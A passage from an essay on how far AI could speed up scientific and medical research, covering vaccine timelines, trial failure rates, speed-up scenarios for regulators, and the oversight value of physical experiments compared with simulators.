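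Amodei's example of speed is the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled its vaccine's design in two days in January 2020, building on years of earlier research, and US regulators authorised it that December. A faster design could have saved at most two days of those eleven months. The trials went quickly partly because companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and partly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked. Amodei says approval took nine months and arguably should have taken about two. But at two months nobody had yet shown that the vaccines prevented illness, so regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels or on trials that deliberately infected volunteers.

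A better simulator could save more time by preventing failures than by shortening the laboratory stage. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. Suppose a company needs three attempts, one after another, and each takes 8.5 years, including a fast laboratory stage of half a year. It gets a working drug after 25.5 years. Eliminating the laboratory stage would cut that to 24 years. If better predictions let the company succeed at the first attempt, it would need only 8.5 years. But this benefit depends on predicting what a drug does in a whole human body, which is what simulators are furthest from being able to do.

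### Forecasts and the time to respond

The possible speed-ups vary so widely that what governments should prepare for depends on which one occurs. The table assumes that experiments now take half of the time and that other work becomes 100 times faster.

| Experimental time replaced | Ten years of research takes | Research done while a government spends two years on a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 4 years' worth |
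| Half | 2.5 years | 8 years' worth |
| 90% | 6.6 months | 36 years' worth |

In the first case, institutions would have to work faster but could mostly keep their present methods. In the last, several new generations of materials or drugs could appear before a regulator finished a rule for one. The regulator would need rules written in advance that take effect automatically when a technology reaches some threshold.

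Forecasters should therefore be careful about turning progress in coding or mathematics into predictions about medicine. An AI system that can do longer software tasks raises s, but beyond a certain point a higher s makes little difference unless r rises too. The effect will also differ between fields. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automated researchers still need to run experiments, and that whether more computing power helps with this depends on the field. Research on molecules could speed up many times over while research on ageing only doubles its pace. Much of either speedup might not show up in economic statistics. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that health research could go faster even if the effect on total growth stays small.

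Outsiders would also get more warning of faster discovery if it came from automated laboratories than if it came from new simulators. Automated laboratories need buildings, robots and chemicals, so outsiders can see them being built and count them. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of them, and Google DeepMind wants governments to fund more and open existing facilities to outside researchers. A new simulator is software, so thousands of laboratories could adopt it within weeks of its release.

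Physical experiments also give people a chance to intervene. In OpenAI's project, chemists decided which proposals to test in the laboratory and kept control of the equipment, which OpenAI considers a safeguard against misuse. If simulation replaced most experiments, someone could develop a dangerous design much further before having to order any chemicals.

Slow experiments will delay the benefits more than they delay some of the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may even speed up the risks, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. His examples are AI systems that help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A company must run years of trials before it can sell a medicine, but an attacker has no such requirement. Governments may therefore have a decade to prepare for new drugs but much less time to protect the laboratories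 that develop them.
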